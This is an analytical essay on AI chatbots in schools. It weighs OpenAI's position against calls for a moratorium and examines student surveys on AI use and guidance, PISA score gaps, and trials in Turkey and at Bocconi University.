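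The evidence for harm also comes from older students, in the Turkish trial and among PISA's 15-year-olds, so both sides are extrapolating to younger children whom these studies didn't include. The case for a moratorium in elementary schools therefore depends on requiring a company that wants its product in front of young children to show first that it helps them. Schools don't require this of every new textbook, but it's more reasonable for a product that can do the exercise for the child.

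Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and started the New York petition, told Fortune that it took more than ten years to get mobile phones banned from schools and that children can't wait that long again. Her point is that removing a technology is much harder than refusing it, because by then schools have signed contracts and teachers have rebuilt their lessons. A one-year pause is easy to reverse if it turns out to be a mistake.

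### What students do at home

OpenAI replies that students will use AI whatever schools decide. When it announced its partnership with CodeAI, it wrote that parents and teachers should also ask whether young people will learn to use AI critically and responsibly. Its blueprint on teenagers called for them to have broad access to AI at home and at school.

Schleicher (2026) gives this reply some support in *Using AI for education, not against it*. Generative AI, he writes, "came in through Wi-Fi", because much of it is free and anyone with a connection can use it without training. The Los Angeles moratorium covers school devices, so a student with a phone can still ask a chatbot to write an essay. If teachers also stop discussing AI, that student gets no advice from school about using it. Children whose parents understand AI will still get advice at home, but others may get none.

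Mamdani accuses the technology industry of wanting people to believe that AI in early education is inevitable and necessary, and says his administration disagrees. His argument is strong for young children, because a seven-year-old's access to a chatbot depends heavily on adults, but it is weaker for 15-year-olds.

Supporters of a moratorium have a better answer for teenagers. Schools control lessons even though they can't control what students do at home, and home use makes lesson time without AI more valuable. A teacher who suspects that students are using chatbots for their homework can move the writing into class, where they have to practise. She can also teach about AI without giving anyone an account. To show that chatbots invent quotations, she could print out a chatbot's answer and have the class check each quotation in the library.

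This answer works well for teaching students to catch errors but less well for teaching habits. A printed exercise can teach a student to distrust a quotation. It probably won't teach her to ask for a hint when she could ask for the full answer, because that takes practice with the tool. OpenAI's case depends on supervised practice at school changing what students do alone at home. Much of its disagreement with the campaigners is about whether that happens, and people could test it by following students from schools that use AI and schools that don't.

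### Where the positions part

OpenAI and its critics disagree partly about facts: whether a teacher's guidance carries over to unsupervised homework, whether a school ban reduces students' total AI use or only moves it to their phones, and whether AI built for teaching can help children under 13. Moderate use may be harmless. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, reported that students who used AI once or twice a week performed about as well as those who didn't use it. If the relationship is causal, it favours limiting teenagers' use over banning it completely, but it wouldn't settle anything about younger children.

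Better data won't resolve the rest of the disagreement. OpenAI worries most about students missing out on help, while the campaigners worry most about children losing practice they can't easily get back. Someone who thinks lost practice is the worse harm will ask for proof before AI is used, even if both harms are equally likely. Schleicher and the Brookings researchers also want more evidence, but they would let teachers work with AI in the meantime.

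People also value the classroom differently. Suppose a trial found that nine-year-olds learned fractions equally well from a chatbot and from a teacher. OpenAI could reasonably count that as a success, particularly where teachers are scarce. Mamdani could still prefer the teacher, because he thinks children should spend their school day with other people.

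## How many students lack guidance: the ThinkYoung survey and other surveys

OpenAI and its critics mostly agree that many students use AI with too little help from adults. In ThinkYoung's survey, the best-known measure of that help, 47% of students said someone had shown them how to use AI. Other researchers have found that between 15% and 50% of students had some kind of guidance, and much of that range is probably due to differences in the questions they asked.

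### How ThinkYoung ran the survey

ThinkYoung surveyed 5,000 students in ten countries. Park's post *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, which draws on ThinkYoung's report, lists 500 students each in Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. ThinkYoung's focus groups can help explain why parents worry about AI, but they can't show how many do.

Blanco writes that ThinkYoung presents its survey as the first study of its scale in EMEA. That can only be true in a narrow sense, perhaps of studies that cover both students and teachers, because EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, surveyed 25,592 children in 17 countries in 2025.

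Park gives the dates, ages and sample sizes, but not how ThinkYoung recruited the students or whether it weighted their answers to make the sample better match the population. He also paraphrases the questions in Korean, and other writers paraphrase them differently. Park wrote that 47% had received guidance on how to use AI for homework. EconoTimes wrote that 47% had been shown how to use AI, without mentioning homework, and Blanco wrote that "someone" had shown them.

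If a computing teacher demonstrates ChatGPT without mentioning homework, her students could answer yes to the general question and no to the one about homework. "Someone" could also mean an older brother rather than a teacher. If ThinkYoung counted help from brothers, fewer than 47% of students learned to use AI at school, and schools are doing worse than the headline suggests.

In Park's version, the 79% covers every student who has ever used AI for homework or an assignment, whether they tried it once or use it every day. Blanco adds that 95% of the teenagers used AI in some part of their lives. So about 16% used AI but had never used it for homework.

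### Clear rules and practical help

ThinkYoung also asked students whether their school had clear guidelines on AI, and 57% said it did. That this is higher than 47% is unsurprising, because setting a rule takes much less effort than teaching a lesson. A school can put up a notice banning AI in graded coursework. A student who reads it can truthfully report clear guidelines even if nobody has shown her how to ask a chatbot for a hint or check its answer. Another student's school might have no AI policy, but a maths teacher there may once have shown the class how to use ChatGPT to find a mistake.

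If these percentages are all shares of the same 5,000 students, at least 10% had clear rules but no guidance, because 53% had no guidance and only 43% didn't report clear rules. That share could be as high as 53%, if every student without guidance went to a school with clear rules.

A government considering OpenAI's advice should therefore expect the 57% to rise if it publishes clear rules for every school. The 47% could stay the same, because someone still has to find the lesson time and know what to demonstrate.

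### How many students use AI without guidance

The 32-point gap means that at least 32% of students used AI without guidance, and the share could be as high as 53%. Counting students helps to show where in that range the true share probably falls.

In a group of 100 students matching ThinkYoung's percentages, 79 have used AI for homework and 47 have had guidance, so between 32 and 53 have used AI without guidance. If all 47 guided students used AI, 79 − 47 = 32 users had no guidance. If all 21 non-users had guidance, only 47 − 21 = 26 users did, and the other 79 − 26 = 53 had none.

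| Assumption | Users with guidance | Users without guidance | Share of users without guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every student with guidance used AI for homework | 47 | 32 | 41% |
| Students with guidance were as likely to use AI as the rest | 37 | 42 | 53% |
| Every non-user had guidance | 26 | 53 | 67% |

The true figure is probably in the upper half of the table. People are more likely to try a tool once they have seen how it works, and students who already use AI have more reason to ask for help with it. Either effect would put the number of unguided users between 32 and 42 in 100. But if the guidance was mostly warnings, it may have discouraged students from using AI, and the number could be above 42.

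All this assumes that ThinkYoung asked everyone both questions. If it asked only AI users about guidance, the 47% is a share of the 79% who used AI, and about 42 students in 100 used AI without guidance. Subtracting 47 from 79 would then be a mistake, because the two percentages would describe different groups. ThinkYoung could clear this up by using its existing data to report the share of AI users who said that nobody had shown them how to use it.

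A government that uses the gap to track progress can also misjudge how much it has made. Suppose a ministry gives AI lessons to ten more students in every hundred, none of whom use AI before or after the lessons. The gap falls from 32 points to 22, but the number of students using AI without guidance stays the same.

### Sampling error and the choice of students

Even a perfectly run survey is slightly off, because the students in it differ by chance from the rest. For a simple random sample, pollsters usually calculate the 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. With 500 students and a share of 50%, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or about 4.4 percentage points. In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the result would be within 4.4 points of the true share among all the students the sample was drawn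 from.

A margin of 4.4 points is small enough for a rough estimate in one country but too large for ranking ten countries. For two countries with samples of 500 each and shares near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 6.2 points. If 50% of students in Austria and 46% in Sweden reported guidance, for example, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

The figures for all 5,000 students are much more precise. Again assuming random sampling, the margin of error is about 1.1 points for the 79% and 1.4 points for the 47%. For the 32-point gap, it is between 1.3 and 2.2 points, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The teacher survey is much less precise, with an overall margin of about 4 points for 600 teachers. If ThinkYoung spread them evenly over 12 countries, it surveyed only 50 in each, and the margin for a single country is about 14 points.

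None of these margins covers errors in how a pollster finds its respondents. Many pollsters use online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. Teenagers who join may spend more time online and use AI more than others. Suppose a panel represents four fifths of teenagers, of whom 79% use AI for homework, and misses the other fifth, of whom only 60% do. The true figure is then about 75%. Surveying 50,000 panel members instead of 5,000 would reduce the sampling error but not this four-point error.

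Surveying students at school avoids that problem because it reaches teenagers who would never join a panel. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Teaching and innovation* (2026) describes an Italian survey in which 5,342 secondary-school pupils filled in a questionnaire in class between March and June 2026, with their teachers' support. With a teacher in the room, though, pupils may be reluctant to admit that they copy from ChatGPT.

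Pollsters can make their choices easy to check by reporting their methods, as Morning Consult does in *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM. It says it interviewed people online and weighted the results. It also gives a margin of error for each group, from 3 points for all 1,019 educators to 6 points for the 261 who worked in high schools.

### What equal samples do to an average

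ThinkYoung surveyed as many students in Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, as in Germany, which has about 84 million. Equal samples are sensible for describing each country separately, but a simple average of the countries underrepresents the larger ones if it is used to describe "European students". France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have about 70% of the ten countries' combined population but only 40% of ThinkYoung's sample.

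This matters more when the countries differ more, and they differ a lot in AI use. Digital Watch's *Young Europeans lead surge in generative AI adoption* reports the share of people aged 16 to 24 who used generative AI in 2025, based on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Four of the countries it names are also in ThinkYoung's survey: Greece (83.5%), Estonia (82.8%), Poland (49.3%) and Italy (47.2%). Their average is 65.7% if each country counts equally, but about 52% if they are weighted by population, because most people in the four live in Italy or Poland.

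The difference is about 14 points, but these four countries are an extreme case because two are small and near the top of the EU ranking, while two are large and near the bottom. The effect across all ten countries is probably much smaller, though it may still have raised the 79% a little, since a tenth of ThinkYoung's students came from Greece and another tenth from Estonia.

Estonia could also have raised the 47%, because its national programme has been bringing AI into upper secondary schools. But even if guidance were 30 points more common there than in the other nine countries, Estonia would add only 3 points to the average.

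ThinkYoung could correct for all this by weighting each country by its population. The result would then depend more heavily on the 500 students in each large country, which would raise the margin of error on the 47% only slightly, from about 1.4 percentage points to 1.7.

### Whether other surveys find as much AI use

Several surveys of teenagers have found AI use close to 79%. Oxford University Press surveyed 2,000 students aged 13 to 18 in the United Kingdom for *Teaching the AI-native generation*, and 80% said they used AI in their schoolwork. Four in five American students use AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford's AI Index, an annual compilation of data on the field, cited in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026). Common Sense Media found a lower figure, 70%, among American high school students.

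JIM 2026, a German survey, covered 1,200 German speakers aged 12 to 19 from late May to early July. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports that 92% had used AI and that 75% of those users used it for homework or learning. That is 69% of all respondents (0.92 × 0.75), ten points below ThinkYoung's average for ten countries. JIM's youngest respondents were a year younger than ThinkYoung's.

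Age makes a large difference, so a survey that starts with nine-year-olds should find less AI use than one that starts with 13-year-olds, even if both are accurate. News4teachers' *Hausaufgaben ohne KI werden zur Ausnahme* (2026) reports that almost all German students aged 16 to 19 use ChatGPT or similar tools for schoolwork. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) reports that about seven in ten children aged 9 to 16 in the EU Kids Online study used some form of generative AI. That figure includes use for fun, so the share who used it for homework can't have been higher and was probably lower.

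The lowest figure comes from Eurostat. In 2025, 39.3% of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education and 63.8% used it for some purpose, according to The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations*. The 39.3% is half of what ThinkYoung found, but Eurostat's total includes young people who are no longer studying. If two thirds of the age group were studying, and only they used AI for formal education, 39.3% of the age group would be 59% of students.

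Timing probably explains some of the remaining 20 points. ThinkYoung did its survey in spring 2026 and, by Park's account, counted anyone who had ever used AI for homework. Euronews (2026) says Eurostat's figures cover the last three months of 2025. A student who tried ChatGPT once, in spring 2025, would count in a survey of whether people had ever used AI but not in one limited to those three months.

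In a 2026 survey by the Flemish Student Union, only 7% of secondary students in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, said they didn't use AI for school assignments. *Most students use AI for schoolwork, study shows* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 30% used AI several times a week and another 20% used it at least daily. These frequencies are more useful to a teacher than the share of students who have ever tried AI, because a student who uses it daily has many more chances to skip the thinking.

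Google and Livity, a youth consultancy, also asked teenagers how often they used AI. They surveyed more than 7,000 people aged 13 to 18 in seven countries, six of which are also in ThinkYoung's survey. Google's *What 7,000 teens in Europe told us about the future of technology* reports that 40% used AI daily or almost daily, though not necessarily for school. Many of ThinkYoung's 79% may therefore be occasional users, whose need for guidance is less urgent.

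### Whether other surveys find as little guidance

Surveys differ more on guidance than on use, because "guidance" can mean many things. For example, a 15-year-old whose chemistry teacher once corrected a lab report with ChatGPT on the classroom screen could tell ThinkYoung that someone had shown her how to use AI. She might still tell another pollster that she hadn't been given enough guidance. And if asked whether a teacher had ever talked to her about using AI safely, she would say no, because the teacher had only talked about chemistry.

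Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*, a follow-up to its 2025 research in the UK, found that just 15% of students said they had been given enough guidance. Students who had received some guidance could still have wanted more. The same students disagreed about what counts as cheating. Only 44% thought it was cheating to have AI complete all of their homework, while almost one in five thought it was cheating just to ask AI for tips. Even students who know how to use AI well could be unsure whether they are allowed to use it.

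Common Sense Media asked American teenagers whether a teacher had ever talked with them about how to use AI safely, and 27% said yes. This question is narrower than ThinkYoung's because it covers only teachers and safety, which excludes help from parents and lessons on writing better prompts.

The Vodafone Foundation's results are closer to ThinkYoung's. Its *AI in European Schools* (2025) surveyed students aged 12 to 17 in seven countries. Of these students, 50% said they got support from teachers and 46% said their school prepared them adequately for AI. These questions are broader, because a teacher can support a student without demonstrating anything. It's a little surprising that 46% chose "adequately" when only 15% of students in Oxford University Press' survey reported enough guidance. Differences in country, age and date may contribute, and so may the questions, since preparing students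 for a future with AI is different from helping them with their current homework.

The gap in Italy is wider than the one ThinkYoung found. Il Sole 24 Ore's *School and technology* reports that 81% of students use AI and 28% learn AI skills in class. National figures can also leave out large regional differences. In Lombardy, it reports, 24% of teachers have training in AI, compared with 18% in Campania and 6% in Lazio, the region around Rome.

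| Survey | Students | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThinkYoung | Ages 13–19, ten European countries | Someone had shown them how to use AI | 47% |
| Vodafone Foundation | Ages 12–17, seven European countries | Support from teachers | 50% |
| Il Sole 24 Ore | Italy | Learning AI skills in class | 28% |
| Common Sense Media | High school students, United States | A teacher had talked with them about using AI safely | 27% |
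| Oxford University Press | United Kingdom | Enough guidance | 15% |

Some numbers in this debate match only by coincidence. Oxford University Press' earlier survey also had a 47% figure, but that was the share of students who felt confident identifying accurate information from AI. Blanco points out that a report on Australian universities, published five days before OpenAI's announcement, also includes a 79% figure. That is the share of university students who want more chances to use advanced AI on real-world projects.

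The arithmetic for ThinkYoung's 100 students also works for the American and Italian surveys, as long as each pair of percentages describes the same students. In the American survey, 70% used AI for schoolwork and 27% had heard from a teacher about safe use, so between 43% and 70% used AI without hearing from a teacher about safe use. In Italy, between 53% and 72% used AI without learning the skills in class. ThinkYoung's range of 32% to 53% is the lowest of the three, so OpenAI did not pick the most alarming survey available.

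### What teachers and parents report

Park's and Blanco's accounts of the ThinkYoung survey concentrate on students, but other pollsters have asked teachers and parents similar questions. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, reported in *7 Prozent der Lehrkräfte haben schon ungeprüft Noten durch KI vergeben* (2026) that 57% of teachers in Germany said their school had clear rules on AI. ThinkYoung's figure for students was also 57%. The match is another coincidence, but it at least suggests that students aren't simply failing to notice rules their teachers consider obvious. Half of the German teachers felt overwhelmed by AI, and 70% thought students' use of it could hardly be controlled.

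American teachers are much less satisfied with their schools' rules. Constantin reports that half of schools have no AI policy and that only 6% of teachers call their school's policy clear. Teachers who don't understand the policy can hardly explain it to their students. Small differences in wording probably don't explain the gap between 57% and 6%, so German schools may really have clearer rules.

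Even so, 83% of American educators in Morning Consult's survey were confident that they were prepared to teach AI literacy. Only 20% of parents said they had clear guidance about how schools were teaching AI. Teachers may be prepared but not have told parents what they do. Some teachers may also overrate themselves, since the survey measured their confidence and didn't test their knowledge.

Common Sense Media surveyed families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Half of the teenagers thought AI would improve their learning, compared with 22% of the parents, but 71% of teenagers and 66% of parents said schools should teach students to use AI responsibly. According to the full report (Common Sense Media, 2026), only a small share of parents knew the safety features of the tools their children use, which means many families would struggle to teach responsible use at home.

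In Morning Consult's survey, just 40% of American parents thought schools should offer AI literacy as a required or elective course. Some of the difference from the 66% in Europe may be cultural, but the wording of the questions may matter too. A parent can easily want a teacher to mention responsible use in an English lesson without wanting a whole course on AI.

### How wrong the figures would have to be

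The exact size of ThinkYoung's gap is uncertain, but more students would still be using AI than have guidance even if the survey had large errors. If it overstated AI use by 10 points (which would bring it down to JIM's 69%) and understated guidance by 10 points, the gap would still be 12 points, and at least 12% of all students would be using AI for homework without guidance. The two errors would have to add up to 32 points to close the gap. That's far more than sampling error could explain, and the surveys with stricter questions about guidance suggest a wider gap.

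A European Commission (2025) interview study of early adopters of generative AI in secondary schools in five countries supports the same conclusion. Most participants said that policies were absent or still in development when the researchers visited, and they wanted national strategies and ethical guidelines. The interviews took place in the early days of the technology, so they help explain how the gap arose but can't show how large it was in 2026.

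ThinkYoung's single survey can't show whether the guidance gap is growing or shrinking. Comparing its 47% with another pollster's earlier figure wouldn't show this either, because differences in wording could easily affect the results more than any change in schools. To measure the trend, a government would have to ask a similar sample the same questions every year, including who gave the guidance, and report the answers separately for students who use AI and those who don't.

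## Whether AI helps learning and whether guidance changes the result

A government could close the guidance gap without improving anyone's education. Whether students learn more depends on how AI affects learning and whether guidance changes that effect. If AI reduces learning, good guidance might make the loss smaller without producing a gain.

Suppose a school sets a maths test without AI. Students who practised without a chatbot average 60 marks, those who practised with a chatbot but no guidance average 50, and those who had a chatbot and guidance average 59. Guidance adds nine marks for students who would use the chatbot anyway, which is a good reason to provide it. But the school would have done slightly better by keeping the chatbot out of maths practice. OpenAI and the campaigners for a moratorium could both quote these results accurately. OpenAI assumes that students already use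 AI, so it would compare 59 with 50, while the campaigners would compare 59 with 60.

### What ThinkYoung's 36% and 18% compare

In ThinkYoung's survey, 36% of students without a teacher's guidance let AI do an assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. Surprisingly, OpenAI left this result out of its own report, even though it supports the company's argument better than the 79% and 47% figures do.

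Park describes the comparison in two ways. His table compares what students do with and without a teacher's guidance, as if ThinkYoung had asked every student about both situations. Below the table, he writes that students who hadn't received guidance were twice as likely to hand over a whole assignment to AI as those who had, as if ThinkYoung had compared two groups. The wording of the questionnaire would show which description is right.

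If ThinkYoung compared students who had guidance with students who did not, chance is not a plausible explanation for the 18-point difference. Assuming random sampling and the same split as in the headline figure (about 2,350 students with guidance and 2,650 without), the margin of error is about 2.4 points. But the groups may have differed before any teacher mentioned AI. Teachers who explain AI may also set better homework, and conscientious students may be more likely to remember getting guidance.

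Sorting would have to be strong to explain the whole difference. If guidance did nothing, and 10% of conscientious students handed over assignments compared with 50% of everyone else, conscientious students would have to make up 80% of the guided group and only 35% of the unguided group to produce the 18% and 36% that ThinkYoung found. Sorting that strong seems unlikely, so guidance may well explain some of the difference, but the survey can't show how much.

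With the same split of guided and unguided students, about 28% of the whole sample now hand assignments over to AI. Even if guidance caused the entire difference between the two groups, giving it to everyone would only lower that share to 18%, or about ten fewer students in every hundred.

If ThinkYoung instead asked the same students about two situations, each student is compared with herself, so differences between students can't explain the result. At least 18% of students would then be reporting that guidance changes what they do. But students can easily guess which answer adults would prefer. They may also take "with a teacher's guidance" to mean an assignment done in class, and a student who stops copying while her teacher is watching hasn't necessarily learned anything about AI.

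This version would even count against the part of OpenAI's case that depends on guided practice at school changing what students do alone. If the same students do their own work only when a teacher guides the assignment, and otherwise give it to AI, the guidance isn't carrying over to unguided work. Teachers would have to guide each assignment separately, which takes far more time than a few lessons on AI at the start of the year.

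In both versions, the 36% and 18% measure behaviour that students reported. Students could plausibly learn less from an assignment if they let a chatbot do it, but ThinkYoung didn't test what anyone had learned.

### The 20-point gap in PISA

More than 760,000 students took part in the PISA tests in 2025, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The OECD asked them how often they used chatbots to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a topic, to draft a writing assignment, and, more generally, "to help me learn". For the three specific tasks, students who didn't use AI scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, on average across OECD countries.

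The average science score in those countries was 482, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The OECD designed the scale so that about 100 points would equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, so the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Schleicher equates it to roughly a year of schooling, but 15-year-olds in the same school year already differ by much more than that. If both groups have a standard deviation of 100 points, a randomly chosen AI user would outscore a randomly chosen non-user about 44% of the time.

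The gap also varies widely by country and kind of use. Schleicher gives the figures for individual countries. For drafting texts with AI, The Star reports that students who never or almost never do it scored 509 and those who do it daily or almost daily scored 481, which is the 28-point gap.

| How students used AI | Where | Difference in average science score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For one of the three specific tasks | OECD average | About 20 points lower |
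| To draft texts, daily or almost daily | OECD average | 28 points lower |
| To draft texts, weekly or daily | New Zealand | 36 points lower |
| To draft texts, weekly or daily | Canada | 29 points lower |
| To draft texts, weekly or daily | Macao | 21 points higher |
| To draft texts, weekly or daily | Thailand | 24 points higher |
| "To help me learn", weekly | OECD average | About the same |

Students counted as "non-users" for one purpose may still use AI for another. For example, a student who writes all her own essays but has a chatbot summarise chapters is a non-user for drafting and a user for summarising. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% of students in OECD countries never or almost never used a chatbot for any of the four purposes.

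The OECD also calculated scores adjusted for socio-economic status, which in effect compares students from similar homes. Family background probably doesn't explain this gap, because background alone would have given frequent AI users higher scores. They tend to come from better-off families, while students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer ones.

The adjustment doesn't account for how good students were at science before they started using chatbots. Suppose chatbots have no effect, strong students average 530 and weak students average 430. If 60% of non-users and 40% of users are strong students, non-users will average 490 and users 470. This 20-point gap would arise just because struggling students were somewhat more likely to use chatbots. The OECD raises this possibility and warns against treating the observed gap as an effect of AI.

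The results by frequency of use also suggest that the gap partly reflects who uses AI. Among students who used it "to help me learn", weekly users did about as well as non-users after the OECD adjusted for background. Daily users did worse, but so did students who used it twice a month or less, who should have been the least affected users if chatbots simply damaged learning.

It's also odd that students who draft essays with AI score lower in science. A student who has a chatbot write her history essay mainly loses practice in history and writing, so you'd expect most of the damage to appear there, though writing may also train reasoning that students need in science. A gap in a fairly distant subject is easier to explain if the students who draft with AI were already behind in most subjects.

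The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Education systems whose students use more AI tend to have lower science scores, but differences in AI use account for only 16% of the variation in scores between systems. The OECD suggests that systems with low scores may have adopted AI faster in the hope of catching up.

Chatbots may still be harmful. A student who drafts every assignment with AI misses practice, and that could explain the 28-point gap. But the gap could also arise because weaker students rely on AI to get through their homework. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that randomly assigns which students get the chatbot.

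### Three things people call guidance

Guidance can take three forms. A teacher can show students how to ask a chatbot for a hint and then check how they used it. A software company can build a chatbot that offers hints and withholds answers. A school can train students to reason carefully without mentioning AI.

ThinkYoung's 47% figure is about people showing students how to use AI, so closing the guidance gap mostly means more guidance from teachers. The best-known experiments tested the other two kinds of guidance. Their results are still relevant, but a minister who reads that "guidance works" should ask which kind the researchers tested.

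### Guidance built into the chatbot

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the Turkish trial that OpenAI cites. The researchers randomly assigned classes at a high school to three groups. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam on the same material without AI or notes.

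One group practised with only their books and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked and behaved much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints instead of full answers. Setting the average of the group without AI at 100 makes the results easy to compare.

| What students practised with | Marks in practice | Marks in the exam without AI |
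| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes only | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

Students who practised with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI while they had it, but 17% worse than that group after they lost it. Many had used it to get answers. Chounta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, a briefing for the European Parliament, says the OECD calls this pattern the "AI learning paradox", in which students' measured performance on a task goes up while their actual learning goes down.

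Built-in guidance clearly made a difference, since the students with the tutor avoided the loss. But they didn't do noticeably better in the exam than students who had no AI, even though their practice marks were more than twice as high. The tutor made AI roughly harmless for learning maths in these sessions. That is good news for a school whose students will use AI anyway, but it gives schools little reason to introduce AI if their students aren't using it.

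The trial also can't show which part of the tutor helped. Besides telling the tutor to hold back answers, the researchers gave it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes. It was therefore more accurate than the plain chatbot, which often got the maths wrong. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, and some of the harm might disappear with them. The harm from copying would probably remain, because copying a correct proof gives a student no more practice than copying a wrong one.

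Students took the exam straight after practice, so the trial provides little evidence of what they remembered at the end of the year. It also took place in a single school. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports that similar studies in Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands produced comparable results. If those studies were as carefully designed, the loss is much less likely to be due to something peculiar to the Turkish school.

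The OECD's Digital Education Outlook 2026 calls for schools to move away from off-the-shelf chatbots such as ChatGPT towards AI built for education, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* describes stronger outcomes from tools grounded in research on learning. The European Commission's review of the evidence found the same. The Harvard physics tutor also fits this pattern, although its students were undergraduates.

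However, "built for education" covers a wide range of products, and how well they appear to work depends on what they are compared with. An educational tool can beat ordinary ChatGPT and still do no better than a textbook, which is more or less what happened in Turkey. Comparing two chatbots can help a ministry choose between them, but to decide whether to buy either, it needs to know how they compare with lessons that don't use AI.

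ChatGPT's Study Mode is comparable to the Turkish tutor because it also asks guiding questions. But the students in Turkey had to use the tool the researchers gave them. A student at home can leave Study Mode or ask another company's chatbot for the answer. Built-in guidance that works well in class could therefore fail at home, unless students come to prefer the hints.

### Training in thinking: the Bocconi trial

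Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, tested whether a short course in causal reasoning would still affect students' work when the students could use ChatGPT. ("LLMs" are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The researchers ran the experiment at Bocconi University in Milan with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance.

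The researchers randomly assigned 13 classes to receive the reasoning training, ChatGPT Edu with the GPT-4o model, both, or neither. Students without the training played a similar game that didn't teach reasoning. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how Bocconi could get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise shop. Master's students marked each answer from 1 to 5, with three markers per answer.

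The training was a game with 12 questions, each with two possible answers. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say what would show they were wrong. For example, a student might suggest emailing graduates about a new sweatshirt. After the training, she might add that the email should work because graduates feel nostalgic around reunions, and that the idea is probably wrong if sales don't rise in reunion month.

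Access to ChatGPT raised marks by about 0.86 points, from an estimated average of 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor training. It also made students' answers more similar to advice from three experts: a marketing professor, a manager of the shop and a former student. Students with ChatGPT included more ideas and argued more coherently. When the researchers accounted for these features and for writing style, the effect of ChatGPT fell to 0.36 points, so better prose didn't explain the whole gain.

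The training did not raise marks and may have lowered them slightly. But students did more to explain why their ideas would work (up about 0.55 standard deviations) and to state what could prove them wrong (up about 0.85). Their ideas were also more varied and less like other students' ideas. Markers rewarded variety within an answer. But because the marking scheme favoured conventional marketing advice, they tended to give lower marks to answers that explained why an idea would work, said what could prove it wrong, or differed from other students' answers. A marker looking for original thinking might have ranked the groups quite differently.

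These effects of the training persisted when students also had ChatGPT, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that students will stop thinking once they have a chatbot. A simple explanation is that the researchers explicitly asked the trained students to use what they had just learned, and the students did so within the same session. The result doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted a month later.

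The trial's 1,053 students provide less information than 1,053 independent students would, because classmates share a timetable and a teacher, so their answers tend to be similar. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per class and ρ measures how similar classmates are. With 81 students per class and a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 5, which makes the trial equivalent to one with about 210 independent students. The effect of ChatGPT is large enough that this probably doesn't matter, but the finding that training didn't raise marks is less secure.

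The bigger limitation is that nobody took a test without AI afterwards. Asirvatham and colleagues write that they can't tell whether the students with ChatGPT gained lasting knowledge or just obtained a better answer. In the Turkish trial, students also produced better work while they had the plain chatbot. The Bocconi result doesn't show whether ChatGPT taught the students any marketing.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company's account of the trial, mostly matches the paper. It describes improvements in students' work and points out that teachers learn less from polished answers about what a student understands. But OpenAI also says students weren't simply handing over their assignments, because they still had to decide what to ask, judge the replies and choose what to submit. The researchers didn't track how students worked, but inferred from the trained students'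 varied ideas that they had kept using their new skill. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the students who had only ChatGPT, some of whom may have pasted in the question and submitted the reply.

OpenAI employees and a contractor were among the authors. The AEA RCT Registry's *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the public record of the trial's plan, lists four investigators from OpenAI. Asirvatham and colleagues say they registered the plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose the most favorable outcome afterwards. Registration doesn't make up for leaving an outcome out of the plan, such as what students could do without ChatGPT.

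The trial supports teaching students to reason, and suggests that they can apply such teaching when ChatGPT is available. But the training had nothing to do with AI, which matters most for the guidance gap. Students didn't learn how chatbots fail or when to use one, so the trial provides no evidence that lessons on using AI improve learning.

### Guidance from a teacher

The argument for teacher guidance is stronger in theory than in the data so far. In *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, another European Parliament briefing, Charisi (2026) shares Schleicher's view that people learn through effort. Unlike a chatbot, the teacher who set an exercise knows which effort it was meant to demand. Charisi therefore wants teachers to decide when and how students use AI, and to have students learn to reason independently in a subject before relying on AI for help with it.

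A chemistry teacher following this advice might have students balance equations by hand for two weeks before letting them ask a chatbot to check their working. Much of the guidance is about when to use the chatbot, which students can't learn from a general lesson on writing prompts.

Charisi cites analyses of many earlier studies, which found that computer tutors helped students when the feedback was structured and fitted into the teaching. Those tutors were mostly older, rule-based software that could mark a step in an algebra problem but couldn't write a student's essay. The studies are good evidence that fitting a tool into lessons matters, but weaker evidence that teachers can keep students from misusing a tool that can do the whole assignment for them.

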